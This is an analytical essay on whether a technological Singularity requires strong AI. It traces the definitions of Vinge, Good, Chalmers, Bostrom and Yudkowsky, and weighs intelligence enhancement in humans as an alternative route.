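# Does a Singularity Require Artificial Intelligence? Intelligence Enhancement and Strong AI as Separate Ideas

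## What do "Singularity", "strong AI" and "intelligence enhancement" mean?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which technology produces minds more intelligent than any human being, and after which those minds set the pace of events. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word in 1983 and made it widely known with the essay *Technological Singularity* (1993). His definition requires only that technology create greater-than-human intelligence, and he counted artificial intelligence (AI) as one of several ways this could happen. Many people now take the word to mean the arrival of AI that matches or overtakes human beings.

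Suppose AI research runs into a permanent barrier and no machine ever thinks. Over a few generations, though, parents choose embryos with the best genetic prospects, surgeons learn to wire computers into healthy brains, and several thousand people grow up who are as far above Isaac Newton in intelligence as Newton was above his schoolmates. They take over the laboratories, and within twenty years physics and medicine have moved past anything their grandparents could follow. Someone who uses "Singularity" to mean thinking machines has to say it hasn't happened, while someone who uses it to mean greater-than-human intelligence will probably say it has, even if they agree on every fact about these people.

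### Von Neumann's remark and Good's machine

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend, who was one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology was progressing ever faster and changing human life. This seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer live as they were used to.

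That is one sentence in a long obituary. Ulam describes the subject of a conversation without quoting it, and does not make clear which of the two men chose the word. He does not mention superhuman minds, either artificial or biological. Von Neumann's own essay in Fortune, *Can we survive technology* (1955), argued similarly that an accelerating industrial revolution was running out of geographical and political room on a finite globe. Vinge likewise thought that von Neumann had "normal progress" in mind. The earliest use of the word therefore describes a break in history and attributes it only to technology in general.

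The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a more definite cause, the ultraintelligent machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines it as a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ...". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

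This argument has a small gap because it doesn't explain why a machine that designs better than people do could design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers fills the gap in *The Singularity* (2010). If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, he reasons, it can design something more intelligent than the most intelligent machine people can design. Since people designed the machine itself, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Chalmers adds that each machine has to do what it is capable of doing, which a war, a ban or lack of interest might prevent. Even if each machine does, the reasoning shows only that each generation can improve on the last. The improvements could keep getting smaller, so the word "explosion" depends on a further assumption about how large and how quick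 the steps are.

Good's 1965 argument is about machines that design better machines, so the machine produced in one round can start work on the next. If the designer is instead an extraordinarily intelligent woman, the process no longer repeats by itself. She may design better machines, in which case the process still depends on AI. Or she may find ways to make people even more intelligent, which Good's premises do not cover.

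The computer scientist B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good took this as proof that very intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought an ultraintelligent one could be built for perhaps double the cost. Until then, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers working very closely together.

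Good's argument is the one most people cite for a machine-made explosion, but a few years earlier he had been more open to the human alternative. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he considered the possibility that machine intelligence has a ceiling, and wrote that the main hope of an "explosive" development in the sciences and arts would then lie with "specially bred men and women". He thought a ceiling unlikely, and added that it might hold only until the artificially bred geniuses worked on it, which would make enhanced people a stage on the way to AI. A note to the essay explains "explosive" as far faster than any science had ever developed before, which is a weaker claim than a chain of minds each designing the next.

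### Two meanings of "strong AI"

The philosopher John Searle distinguished strong from weak AI in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Weak AI is the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind", that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how human beings understand them. Strong AI in Searle's sense was a thesis that some researchers held, and it implied nothing about how much a machine could do.

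Later writers turned "strong AI" into a name for a kind of machine, and many of them judge the machine by its abilities. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses the term for systems that come closer to human intelligence in flexibility or generality, and cites chatbots that can talk and write on many subjects as a sign that strong AI is becoming a reality. For List, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which equals or exceeds human intelligence across many tasks, is a further step. The survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) ranks the two terms the other way round. It requires only broad problem-solving ability for AGI, but for strong AI it also requires real mental states and subjective experience. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, list "strong AI", "human-level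 AI" and "superintelligence" among the terms whose meaning researchers dispute.

One of Searle's own examples shows how much the two meanings of "strong AI" differ. Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written a program that answered questions about simple stories, such as one in which a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer that he did not, although the story never says so. Some enthusiasts held that the program literally understood the story. If they were right, it was strong AI in Searle's sense, even though its abilities were modest. A vastly larger program that answered every question in every field at least as well as the best human expert would be strong AI by the standard of capability. But Searle held that running a program is never by itself enough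 for understanding, so he would say that this program understood nothing, just as he said of Schank's.

Searle accepted that machines could think but denied that a program alone could. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which uses "strong AI" in his sense, points out that he counted brains as machines and allowed that other machines with the same causal powers could think.

Good's argument requires only that a machine be able to design a better machine, whether or not it has a mind. Chalmers therefore measures intelligence by behaviour for the purposes of the argument. From here on, "strong AI" alone means AI at least as capable as a human in every area, which is also the most common meaning of AGI. References to Searle's sense always include his name.

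Intelligence "across the board" is hard to measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that intelligence does not fall on a single scale, because any overall score depends on how one weights different tasks. They expect AI systems to remain superhuman in some areas while failing surprisingly in others. This makes it hard to say when strong AI has arrived. The same problem would arise with enhanced people if they became better at mathematics but no better at judging other people.

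### Intelligence enhancement

Intelligence enhancement is any technology that makes people more intelligent, individually or in groups. It may work through genes, as in embryo selection, where a couple with several embryos from fertility treatment could use a genetic prediction of intelligence to choose which one to implant. Good's "specially bred men and women" would be an older and cruder version of the same idea. *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012) goes further and describes people who repeatedly rewrite their own genetic "source code".

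Enhancement may also work through implants. A brain-computer interface is a device that passes signals directly between a brain and a computer. In 1993 Vinge thought that a link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise communicate only by picking from menus. A link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. The stroke patient's device repairs a loss, but a similar link would be an enhancement if it helped a healthy person remember or work out things that no unaided brain could.

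Networks are the least exotic example of intelligence enhancement. A research team with good shared software may solve problems that none of its members could solve alone, and Vinge suggested treating such a group as a "combination organism". The group gains ability without any member becoming more intelligent, and one may doubt whether a group is the kind of thing that can be more intelligent than Newton. Vinge called enhancement through computers, interfaces and networks "intelligence amplification" (IA), so embryo selection is enhancement but not IA.

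Most enhancement is modest. Vinge thought that in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good computer could already get full marks on any written intelligence test, and no break in history followed. Superhuman intelligence is what matters for the Singularity, meaning intelligence greater than that of the most intelligent unenhanced human who has ever lived. The definition leaves enhanced people out of the comparison because otherwise each of them would raise the standard for the next, and no human could ever be superhuman.

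Superintelligence is far beyond the human range. Chalmers suggests a gap at least as wide as the one between a mouse and the most intelligent human. Writers often include AI in the meaning of the word without saying so. Chilson and Schwitzgebel introduce superintelligence as "a form of AI", and a few lines later quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers "any intellect" that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. A sufficiently enhanced human would meet Bostrom's definition but not theirs.

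### A result and a means

Vinge defined the Singularity by its result. It is the event in which technology creates superhuman intelligence and history breaks with its past. Strong AI is a kind of machine, and it is one possible route to the Singularity because it is one of the technologies that might first produce this result.

As defined, a Singularity and strong AI could each occur without the other. Engineers might build machines that equal an average person at everything and then find no way to improve them, which would be strong AI without a Singularity. If AI research failed but enhanced scientists reached superhuman intelligence, that would seem to be a Singularity without strong AI. So far this is only a point about definitions, and it would be much less interesting if people could reach superhuman intelligence only with the help of strong AI, or if their implants did so much of the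 thinking that the implants were themselves AI.

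## Who defined the Singularity without AI, and why?

Vinge defined the Singularity without AI from his first piece on the subject. In January 1983 he wrote in the magazine Omni that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own", and that human history would then reach "a kind of singularity", as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. The passage does not mention computers. It is the earliest quotation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry.

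He told the magazine Locus in 2001 that the idea came to him on a scientific panel in 1982. He realized that if anyone ever produced an intelligence equal to a human being's, things would very soon be different, because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. What followed would therefore be in some sense unknowable. He was probably thinking of machines, since human-level biological intelligence already exists. But his reason for expecting a break in history applies to any inventors far more intelligent than we are, whether or not they are machines, because we can't foresee what they will invent.

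### The four means of 1993

Vinge gave the full definition at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He wrote that the cause of the coming change is "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater-than-human intelligence", and he named four ways science might create them. Engineers may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as superhuman entities. Links between people and computers may become so intimate that the users "may reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". Biologists may also find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

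The later items on Vinge's list have to meet a lower standard. The computers have to be superhumanly intelligent, but the users of an intimate interface only have to be reasonably considered so, and biology only has to improve the natural human intellect. A pill that made every adult slightly better at arithmetic would do that without producing anyone more intelligent than Newton. To lead to a Singularity, the biological route has to do much more than Vinge's sentence requires.

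Vinge expected progress to become much faster once superhuman minds were driving it, and he saw no reason why that progress should not include creating still more intelligent entities in still less time. He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt to a problem no faster than natural selection works, whereas people can adapt thousands of times faster by imagining what would happen and dropping the bad ideas. Superhuman minds would run such simulations faster still. The analogy suits computers very well, but an improved human brain might have better judgement without being faster.

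Vinge, however, thought the quality of thought mattered more than its speed. He called a mind that only thinks faster than a human "weakly" superhuman. A strongly superhuman mind would think in a different way, and he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight.

Vinge insisted on superhuman minds because he thought that technology would stall without them. In a remark about von Neumann, he called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and wrote that without it there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He was referring to *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), in which Gunther Stent predicted an end of progress. In Vinge's version of that future, computers become very powerful, but people cannot automate the design work needed to improve them further, and no superhuman mind emerges. The period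 looks like a golden age, but progress stops. Vinge noted that Stent himself accepted that superhuman minds would overturn this forecast.

A few pages later, though, Vinge calls something else, "the intellectual runaway", the essence of the Singularity. He seems to have assumed that superhuman minds would always set off a runaway, so he didn't need to choose between the two. The choice matters for enhanced people, because a generation of scientists more intelligent than Newton would be superhuman, but there would be no runaway if their children were no more intelligent than they were.

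### Are several routes a reason for confidence?

Vinge writes that having four possible means is "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur". He still held this view in *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk (Vinge, 2010), where he called the breadth of relevant projects one of the strongest arguments that the Singularity is likely. He estimated that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were involved, many without knowing it.

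The reasoning is sound if the routes are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four has a 30% chance of success by some date. The chance that all four fail is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 76%.

But Vinge points out in the sentence after his list that the routes are not independent, because computers, networks and interfaces all depend on better computer hardware. Suppose that hardware has an even chance of improving enough, and that each of these three routes has a 60% chance of success if it does and none if it doesn't. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the three now tend to fail together, and the chance that all of them fail is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.4³), or about 53%. With an independent biological route at 30%, the chance that at least one route works falls from 76% to 63%.

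In 2003 Vinge annotated the essay and added that the biological route depends on hardware too, "although in an indirect way". He doesn't explain how, but biologists need a great deal of computing to make sense of genes and brains. If the biological route needs the hardware just as much as the others do, the chance that something works falls to 49%. It can never rise above 50%, however many such routes one adds, because having several routes protects against the failure of one project but not against the failure of something they all need. The inference survives in a weaker form, since 49% is still better than the 30% that any single route offers.

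Vinge's account of how the Singularity might fail to happen leaves out the biological route. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of the participants conjectured that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of the day might fall short of a brain by ten orders of magnitude. If so, Vinge wrote, "we might never see a Singularity". He thought the same would follow if Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right about machine minds. But powerful neurons would not prevent anyone from breeding or engineering better brains, and might even help. Vinge's forecast has the same bias. He expected the Singularity between 2005 and 2030 based largely on the trend in hardware, which is a weak guide to when biologists will succeed.

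In his 2010 notes, Vinge observed that computing power still seemed to be on the path that the roboticist Hans Moravec had projected, but by then he was more worried about software. In his 2003 annotations, he had written that the strongest argument against the Singularity was that people might build machines with enough raw power and still be unable to organise the parts into anything superhuman. He offered a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", according to which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. Under this law, each thousandfold gain in hardware adds the same fixed amount to what software can do, so software would improve only linearly as hardware grew exponentially.

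This barrier would most affect AI, networks and the more ambitious interfaces. It would hardly affect the work of an embryo clinic. The biological route adds the most to Vinge's confidence because it shares the fewest weaknesses with the other routes, but he discusses it least.

### Ordinary research as a route

Vinge wrote in 1993 that when people speak of creating superhumanly intelligent beings, "they are usually imagining an AI ...". He wanted readers to see that research on networks and interfaces was just as profound, and he thought it was very likely an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence. He listed projects for intelligence amplification to show what such research could look like in an ordinary computer science department.

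One project concerns hill-climbing, a method in which a program starts from one solution to a problem and repeatedly moves to a slightly better one nearby. The program may stop at a solution that is better than its neighbors but much worse than another not far away. When a problem has hundreds of variables, nobody can picture the whole range of solutions. Vinge suggested displays and controls that would let a person use intuition to decide where to search while the computer did the climbing. He also thought the decision-support programs of the time behaved too much like oracles, and that users should be able to guide them.

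Another project was the internet. In the symposium version of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that it might "run us into the Singularity before anything else". He thought the computer systems of the day would already have collapsed under their own complexity if their maintainers had not been able to draw on the "group mind" of Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The version he published later that year in the *Whole Earth Review* leaves out both remarks.

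Vinge's most radical proposal was to experiment on animal embryos. He thought it would be extremely hard to fit a fast connection into an adult brain, beside the pathways already there. If the grid of electrodes were present while the brain was forming, the brain might grow around it. He expected no success in the first years, but in the long run such work might produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities". He had written about amplification 17 years before the piece in Omni, in "Bookworm, Run!" (1966), a story about a chimpanzee whom experimenters have raised to human intelligence.

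Apart from the embryos, none of this looks much like creating a superhuman mind. Vinge argues that small gains add up. He counts every improvement in people's access to information, or in their ability to pass it on, as "in some sense" an increase over natural intelligence. That may be true, but it leaves open how large an increase would be enough. With networks in particular, it is hard to say when the threshold has been crossed.

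### The 1998 discussion

In September 1998, the economist Robin Hanson tried to get a more exact claim out of Vinge by organising a debate on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group who hoped to use technology to extend human life and abilities. He later published extracts as *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). Hanson had noticed that many people saw "big fast change coming" but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Whenever someone criticised one version, someone else would bring up another. John Clark, for example, answered doubts about AI by saying that nanotechnology was a second path and quantum computing perhaps a third, and that "you only need one path to go somewhere".

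Clark's list shows how easily the argument from many routes can be taken too far. Nanotechnology, building things atom by atom, might help someone make a superhuman mind, but it isn't one. Under Vinge's definition, it counts as a path to the Singularity only if it leads to such a mind.

Vinge replied by reducing his idea to two points, neither of which mentions a machine. The first is that the creation of superhuman intelligence appears plausible if technical progress continues for some years. The second is that its existence would lead to forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He added that he was not specifying what the world would look like afterwards.

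Vinge also gave rough odds, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden Singularity arising from "fine-grained" distributed systems, vast numbers of small computers spread through everyday objects. The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", Gregory Stock's idea, from his book of that name, that humanity and its technology together form a single superorganism. Neither a self-contained AI nor biology appears by name among these four. The odds also fit badly with the idea that we can safely expect a Singularity because many routes lead to it, since in his second most likely outcome a single problem blocks most of those routes.

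Hanson had believed that Vinge rejected brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed simulation of a particular person's brain, but Vinge said he had not. He liked that emulation avoids most people's arguments that the Singularity is impossible, though simply running a simulated person faster would make them only weakly superhuman.

The philosopher Max More pointed out that Vinge recognised several possible routes to the Singularity, including networks, interfaces and biotechnology as well as the awakening of a computer. He thought that superintelligence would most likely come from closer integration of people and machines. He expected this to speed up progress without a sudden break, because even a superintelligence would need money, cooperation and time to change the physical world.

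Damien Sullivan suggested that if groups can count as superhuman, the world already has superhuman intelligences. No single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet companies build them. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind but bases decisions on more work than any one mind could do. Vinge had heard this objection at an AI conference in 1982, when someone in the audience told him that this kind of Singularity happened centuries ago. One can answer that a company isn't an "entity" in the right sense, or that its intelligence isn't general enough, but Vinge's definition doesn't settle either question. The network route is therefore the weakest of his alternatives to AI. If the threshold is low enough for a well-connected group to pass, the Singularity has probably already happened without making history impenetrable.

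Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge also had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast things would then move, but they were not part of the concept, and Hanson thought Vinge was unwilling to defend them.

This is a fair description of the definition, though I think less damaging than it sounds.

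A definition of the Singularity only has to identify the event. Claims about how soon or how suddenly it will happen are separate, and they need different evidence for AI than for intelligence enhancement, because a computer might improve overnight while a child designed to be more intelligent would take decades to grow up.

### Later lists

Vinge continued to revise the possible routes to the Singularity but kept the result the same. In his conference notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described the essential change as the development of "creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans". He also included bioscience under intelligence amplification, making that term broader than it was in 1993.

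In 2008 he gave biology its own place again. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* reproduces the five scenarios that he set out for an engineering magazine, any of which he thought could happen by 2030:

- **AI:** people create superhuman artificial intelligence in computers.
- **Intelligence amplification:** people enhance human intelligence through interfaces with computers.
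- **Biomedical:** people become more intelligent through direct improvements to the working of their brains.
- **Internet:** humanity, with its networks, computers and databases, becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being.
- **Digital Gaia:** the network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects becomes effective enough to count as one.

Three of Vinge's five scenarios include human beings in the superhuman mind. Digital Gaia does not, and its intelligent network of processors seems to be an AI, even if nobody set out to build one. By 2010 Vinge had dropped the biomedical scenario from the list. He now wrote that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context, but he also widened the definition to cover creatures that people might "create (or become)".

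### An AI institute with a broader definition

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used much the same definition. In an early statement, which Nova quoted in *The Singularity Institute* in April 2004, the institute predicted that humanity would soon be able to create minds more intelligent than its own, whether by enhancing the brain, connecting it directly to computers or building AI. The institute called this event the Singularity and described itself as "devoted solely to creating" it. It expected the effect to snowball as the first smarter minds created even smarter ones.

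*What is the Singularity?* (2010), a short text, gives nearly the same definition but adds genetic engineering and brain emulation to the routes, which it describes as "several independent technologies". Calling them independent is a stronger claim than Vinge's, and his remarks about hardware are a good reason to doubt it.

Despite having AI in its name, the institute defined its goal without AI, as smarter-than-human intelligence of any kind. Under this definition, someone who works on AI has to show that it is a better way to reach the goal than brain surgery or genetics. If "Singularity" just meant the arrival of superhuman AI, it would be trivial that AI research leads there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, still introduces AI as "one of the technologies" that might break the upper limit on intelligence. But he now advises readers to forget the word "Singularity" because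 of what it has come to suggest.

Vinge's definition, by contrast, let him separate his idea from von Neumann's, because it required more than faster technology. It also let him explain why the future should become unknowable and not merely strange, and tell interface researchers that their work mattered as much as AI did. He had hoped to find a clearly safer path among their projects. He didn't, but he thought they might at least provide more options.

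Even so, Vinge often described the event in terms of machines when he was being brief. In a 1995 Wired interview, archived by Elon University, he reasoned that machines as smart as humans would lead to machines smarter than any human, and said "That's the end of the human era". Brand's *Non-Singularity scenarios* summarises a later talk in which Vinge had AIs drive the whole transformation. *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, by the physicist Michael Nielsen, restates the 1993 essay as a sequence of claims that begins with computers of human intelligence and continues with computers that improve themselves. In 2008, Glenn Zorpette introduced the magazine issue containing Vinge's five scenarios by writing that the Singularity is supposed to begin soon after engineers build the first computer with greater-than-human intelligence.

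## Would enhanced humans meet the definitions of a Singularity?

Vinge's definition allows for enhanced humans, but it is one of many. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings of the term and notes that many writers, including Vinge, combine several. The meanings include the emergence of superintelligence, the moment when growth begins to slow, and an infinite rate of progress, which hardly anyone thinks plausible. Sandberg found three main groups of meanings: accelerating change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence.

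In the hypothetical world described earlier, AI research has failed, but several thousand enhanced people are as much more intelligent than Newton as Newton was than his schoolmates. They use ordinary computers, their brains run at the usual speed, and their children take as long to grow up as anyone else's.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), Yudkowsky complained that people were mashing separate ideas together into "Singularity paste". He divided the ideas into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

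| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology helps to produce more technology, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to the future. | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so one can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive. |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from anything before it. | Only a mind at least as intelligent can know what a superhuman mind would do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable. |
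| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that increases intelligence creates a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress runs at the speed of transistors until it produces superintelligence. |

Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might try to describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, past the arrival of superhuman AI. The strong event-horizon claim rules out any such prediction, and the strong intelligence-explosion claim implies that progress would be far ahead of Moore's law by then. The three strong claims could not easily all be true, so failing to meet one of them does not count especially against enhanced humans.

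The core claim about accelerating change is about technology in general and could be true with or without superhuman minds. A society of enhanced humans would meet this definition if its inventions helped its scientists invent still more. This could happen even if their brains were slow. In the 1998 debate, Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran no faster. He added that computer processors had become much faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress.

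The strong claim fits this imagined world poorly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known member of the accelerating-change school, predicted human-level AI by 2030, but in this world it never arrives. A generation of extraordinary scientists would also probably make the curve jump. Even the real world may not satisfy the core claim. A reader commenting on an essay by More calculated that American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020. More replied that many people who expect a Singularity expect a break in the trend, not a smooth exponential. If so, the trend is weak evidence either way.

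Enhanced humans pass the core event-horizon test almost by definition, because Yudkowsky's statement of it includes both brain-computer interfaces and AI among the technologies that might improve on human intelligence.

His example for the strong claim is the chess computer Deep Blue. Only someone who plays chess at its level can predict its moves. The same reasoning applies to an enhanced person, but it also applies to Newton. His schoolmates could not have worked out his next theorem, yet the future did not become absolutely unpredictable to them. Someone who cannot predict any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win. The strong claim therefore seems false for enhanced humans, and the Deep Blue example doesn't establish it for machines either.

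The intelligence-explosion school descends from Good's argument about machines, but Yudkowsky explained its core claim with enhanced humans. He wrote that if people had brain-computer interfaces that made them more intelligent, they would probably design the next generation of interfaces. The imagined society meets this school's definition if some of its members work on enhancement and succeed.

The strong claim has two separable parts. The first is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement, as in a nuclear chain reaction. This could be true whether a round of improvement takes a day or a generation. The second is that progress moves from the timescale of neurons to that of transistors, which is impossible for enhanced humans with ordinary brains. Chalmers similarly distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines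 design faster processors in less and less time, and points out that either could in principle happen without the other. This society could have at most an intelligence explosion at human speed.

### Bostrom's three claims

Bostrom had drawn a similar distinction in 1998, nine years before Yudkowsky. In a comment for Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he distinguished verticality, meaning that technological development becomes extremely fast, from superintelligence and from unpredictability.

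Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three claims, but couldn't tell which of them were part of the definition. If superintelligence arrived and progress became extremely fast, but the future turned out to be predictable, we could say either that there had been no Singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong that it would make the future unpredictable. Bostrom called the choice purely verbal, but worth settling so that people would not misunderstand each other.

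Vinge regarded verticality as a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. If a society of enhanced humans changed slowly, it would therefore still be a Singularity for him, though one that developed in a way he had not expected. Someone who included verticality in the definition would have to say that no Singularity had happened.

The superintelligence that Bostrom discussed in his comment runs on computers, either as a program or as an uploaded copy of an outstanding human brain. Enhanced people with biological brains would not qualify under a definition limited to that kind of superintelligence. Vinge's claim covers superhuman minds of every kind, so enhanced people could qualify under it if their intelligence were far enough above the human range.

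Enhanced humans probably don't meet the definition that requires the future to be unpredictable. Bostrom rejected this requirement even for machines. He argued that people will create the first superintelligences, or perhaps become them, and so can influence what those minds value. Someone who knew those values could predict a good deal about the world that followed. This argument is stronger for enhanced people, because nobody would have to put human values into them. Chalmers expects that extended or emulated humans would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from. But parents might use the same genetic tools to change their children's temperaments, which would weaken the argument.

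Verticality is the hardest criterion for enhanced humans to meet, largely because people can't be copied. *Models of Technological Singularity* (Sandberg, 2013) describes an economic model by Hanson in which machines can substitute for human workers. In it, the economy grows at least ten times as fast as today's and doubles within months. This is partly because Hanson assumed that computer technology improves faster than other technology, and partly because factories can make more machines whenever there is demand, whereas "humans have to grow up". A company can also copy one machine's training to others, but each enhanced child would have to learn calculus separately, even if she could do so at six.

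Past changes in growth offer one way to judge what counts as "extremely fast." Hanson also fitted a series of growth modes to estimates of world output over the last two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming, and every 6.3 years under industry. If enhanced scientists cut the doubling time to one year, growth would be about six times faster than under industry, a much smaller change than the arrival of farming or industry, each of which made growth more than a hundred times faster. Sandberg remarks that Hanson's model is unusual in implying that several singularities, meaning radical transitions to a new kind of growth, have already happened. A Singularity in that sense doesn't require superhuman minds.

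### Nanotechnology without superintelligence

Bostrom and Vinge both said that mature nanotechnology, including a machine that can assemble almost anything from atoms, would not be a Singularity if engineers developed it before anyone created a superintelligence. Their agreement seems to support a definition in terms of minds, which enhanced humans would meet.

Their reasons differ. Vinge thought that people's tools and design problems would become so complex that progress would level off, as in Stent's golden age. This world lacks minds that can make full use of its tools, and enhanced humans would have such minds. Bostrom expected progress to be very fast by today's standards, but thought that the design problems would be huge and that nanotechnology would take several years to produce most things. He did not call this a Singularity, mainly because of the delay. By that standard, a society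 that needs twenty years to raise its next scientists has less claim to a Singularity than one that needs several years to redesign its goods.

Bostrom also considered the opposite case, superintelligence without nanotechnology. He thought there might still be a Singularity, because important features of the world could become radically different in a very short time, although nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer within a few days.

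Vinge was less demanding and counted both fast and slow transitions as Singularities. His *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* distinguished a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning, from a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. He hoped for the soft one. In 1998 he had agreed that intelligence amplification might be slow to develop, but he thought it might become explosive once it happened. Sandberg goes further and allows for singularities that unfold over human lifetimes or even historical periods.

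In the 2005 talk, Vinge suggested that the closest analogy to the Singularity was perhaps the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom, rather than the printing press, agriculture or fire. That rise took far longer than any of the scenarios under discussion. If it is the best analogy, it supports the idea that a Singularity is a very deep change, but gives little reason to think it must be quick.

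### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses "singularity" for an intelligence explosion, so his standard is higher than Vinge's. In his reply to critics, he writes that greater-than-human intelligence is an important topic but "falls short of a full singularity". He requires a rapid increase to superintelligence, with each generation of intelligent systems creating a more intelligent one.

His argument uses three levels. Chalmers defines AI as artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is superintelligence, which he measures by the gap between a mouse and the most intelligent human. The argument runs as follows, provided that no "defeater" intervenes at any step:

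1. People will create AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So the world will contain AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything, such as a war or a ban, that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings. Chalmers does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

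He calls premise 1 the equivalence premise. One argument for it is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. Another is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so intelligent designers should be able to produce it much faster.

Premise 2, the extension premise, depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. People have been able to improve almost every program ever written. If engineers create AI by programming or machine learning, they can probably improve the program or the learning process to get AI+.

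The amplification premise, premise 3, is Good's chain of machines that design better machines. Chalmers assumes that the ability to design intelligent systems rises in proportion to intelligence, which keeps the steps from shrinking. He calls this the proportionality thesis. Enough steps of the same size lead to AI++. Without the thesis, the steps may shrink too fast to get there. Gains of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, would never raise intelligence more than about 21% above the starting point.

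### The same argument for people

The argument needs only a few changes to apply to enhancement:

1. There are human-level minds.
2. If there are human-level minds, there will be enhanced people more intelligent than any unenhanced human, absent defeaters.
3. If there are such people, there will be enhanced people as far beyond Newton as Newton was beyond a mouse, absent defeaters.
4. Therefore there will be such people, absent defeaters.

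Premise 1 now comes free. Nobody has to show that a machine can think or that engineers can emulate a brain.

But the premise also gives the argument less support than the one it replaces. If engineers built a human-level AI, they would have a working method for making minds and could start improving it right away. The existence of human beings doesn't give anyone such a method. People have had human-level minds for a hundred thousand years without producing superhuman ones, so it would be odd to add "soon after" to premise 2. "Soon after" would have to be measured from the arrival of a new enhancement technology, and the argument would then depend on how good that technology is.

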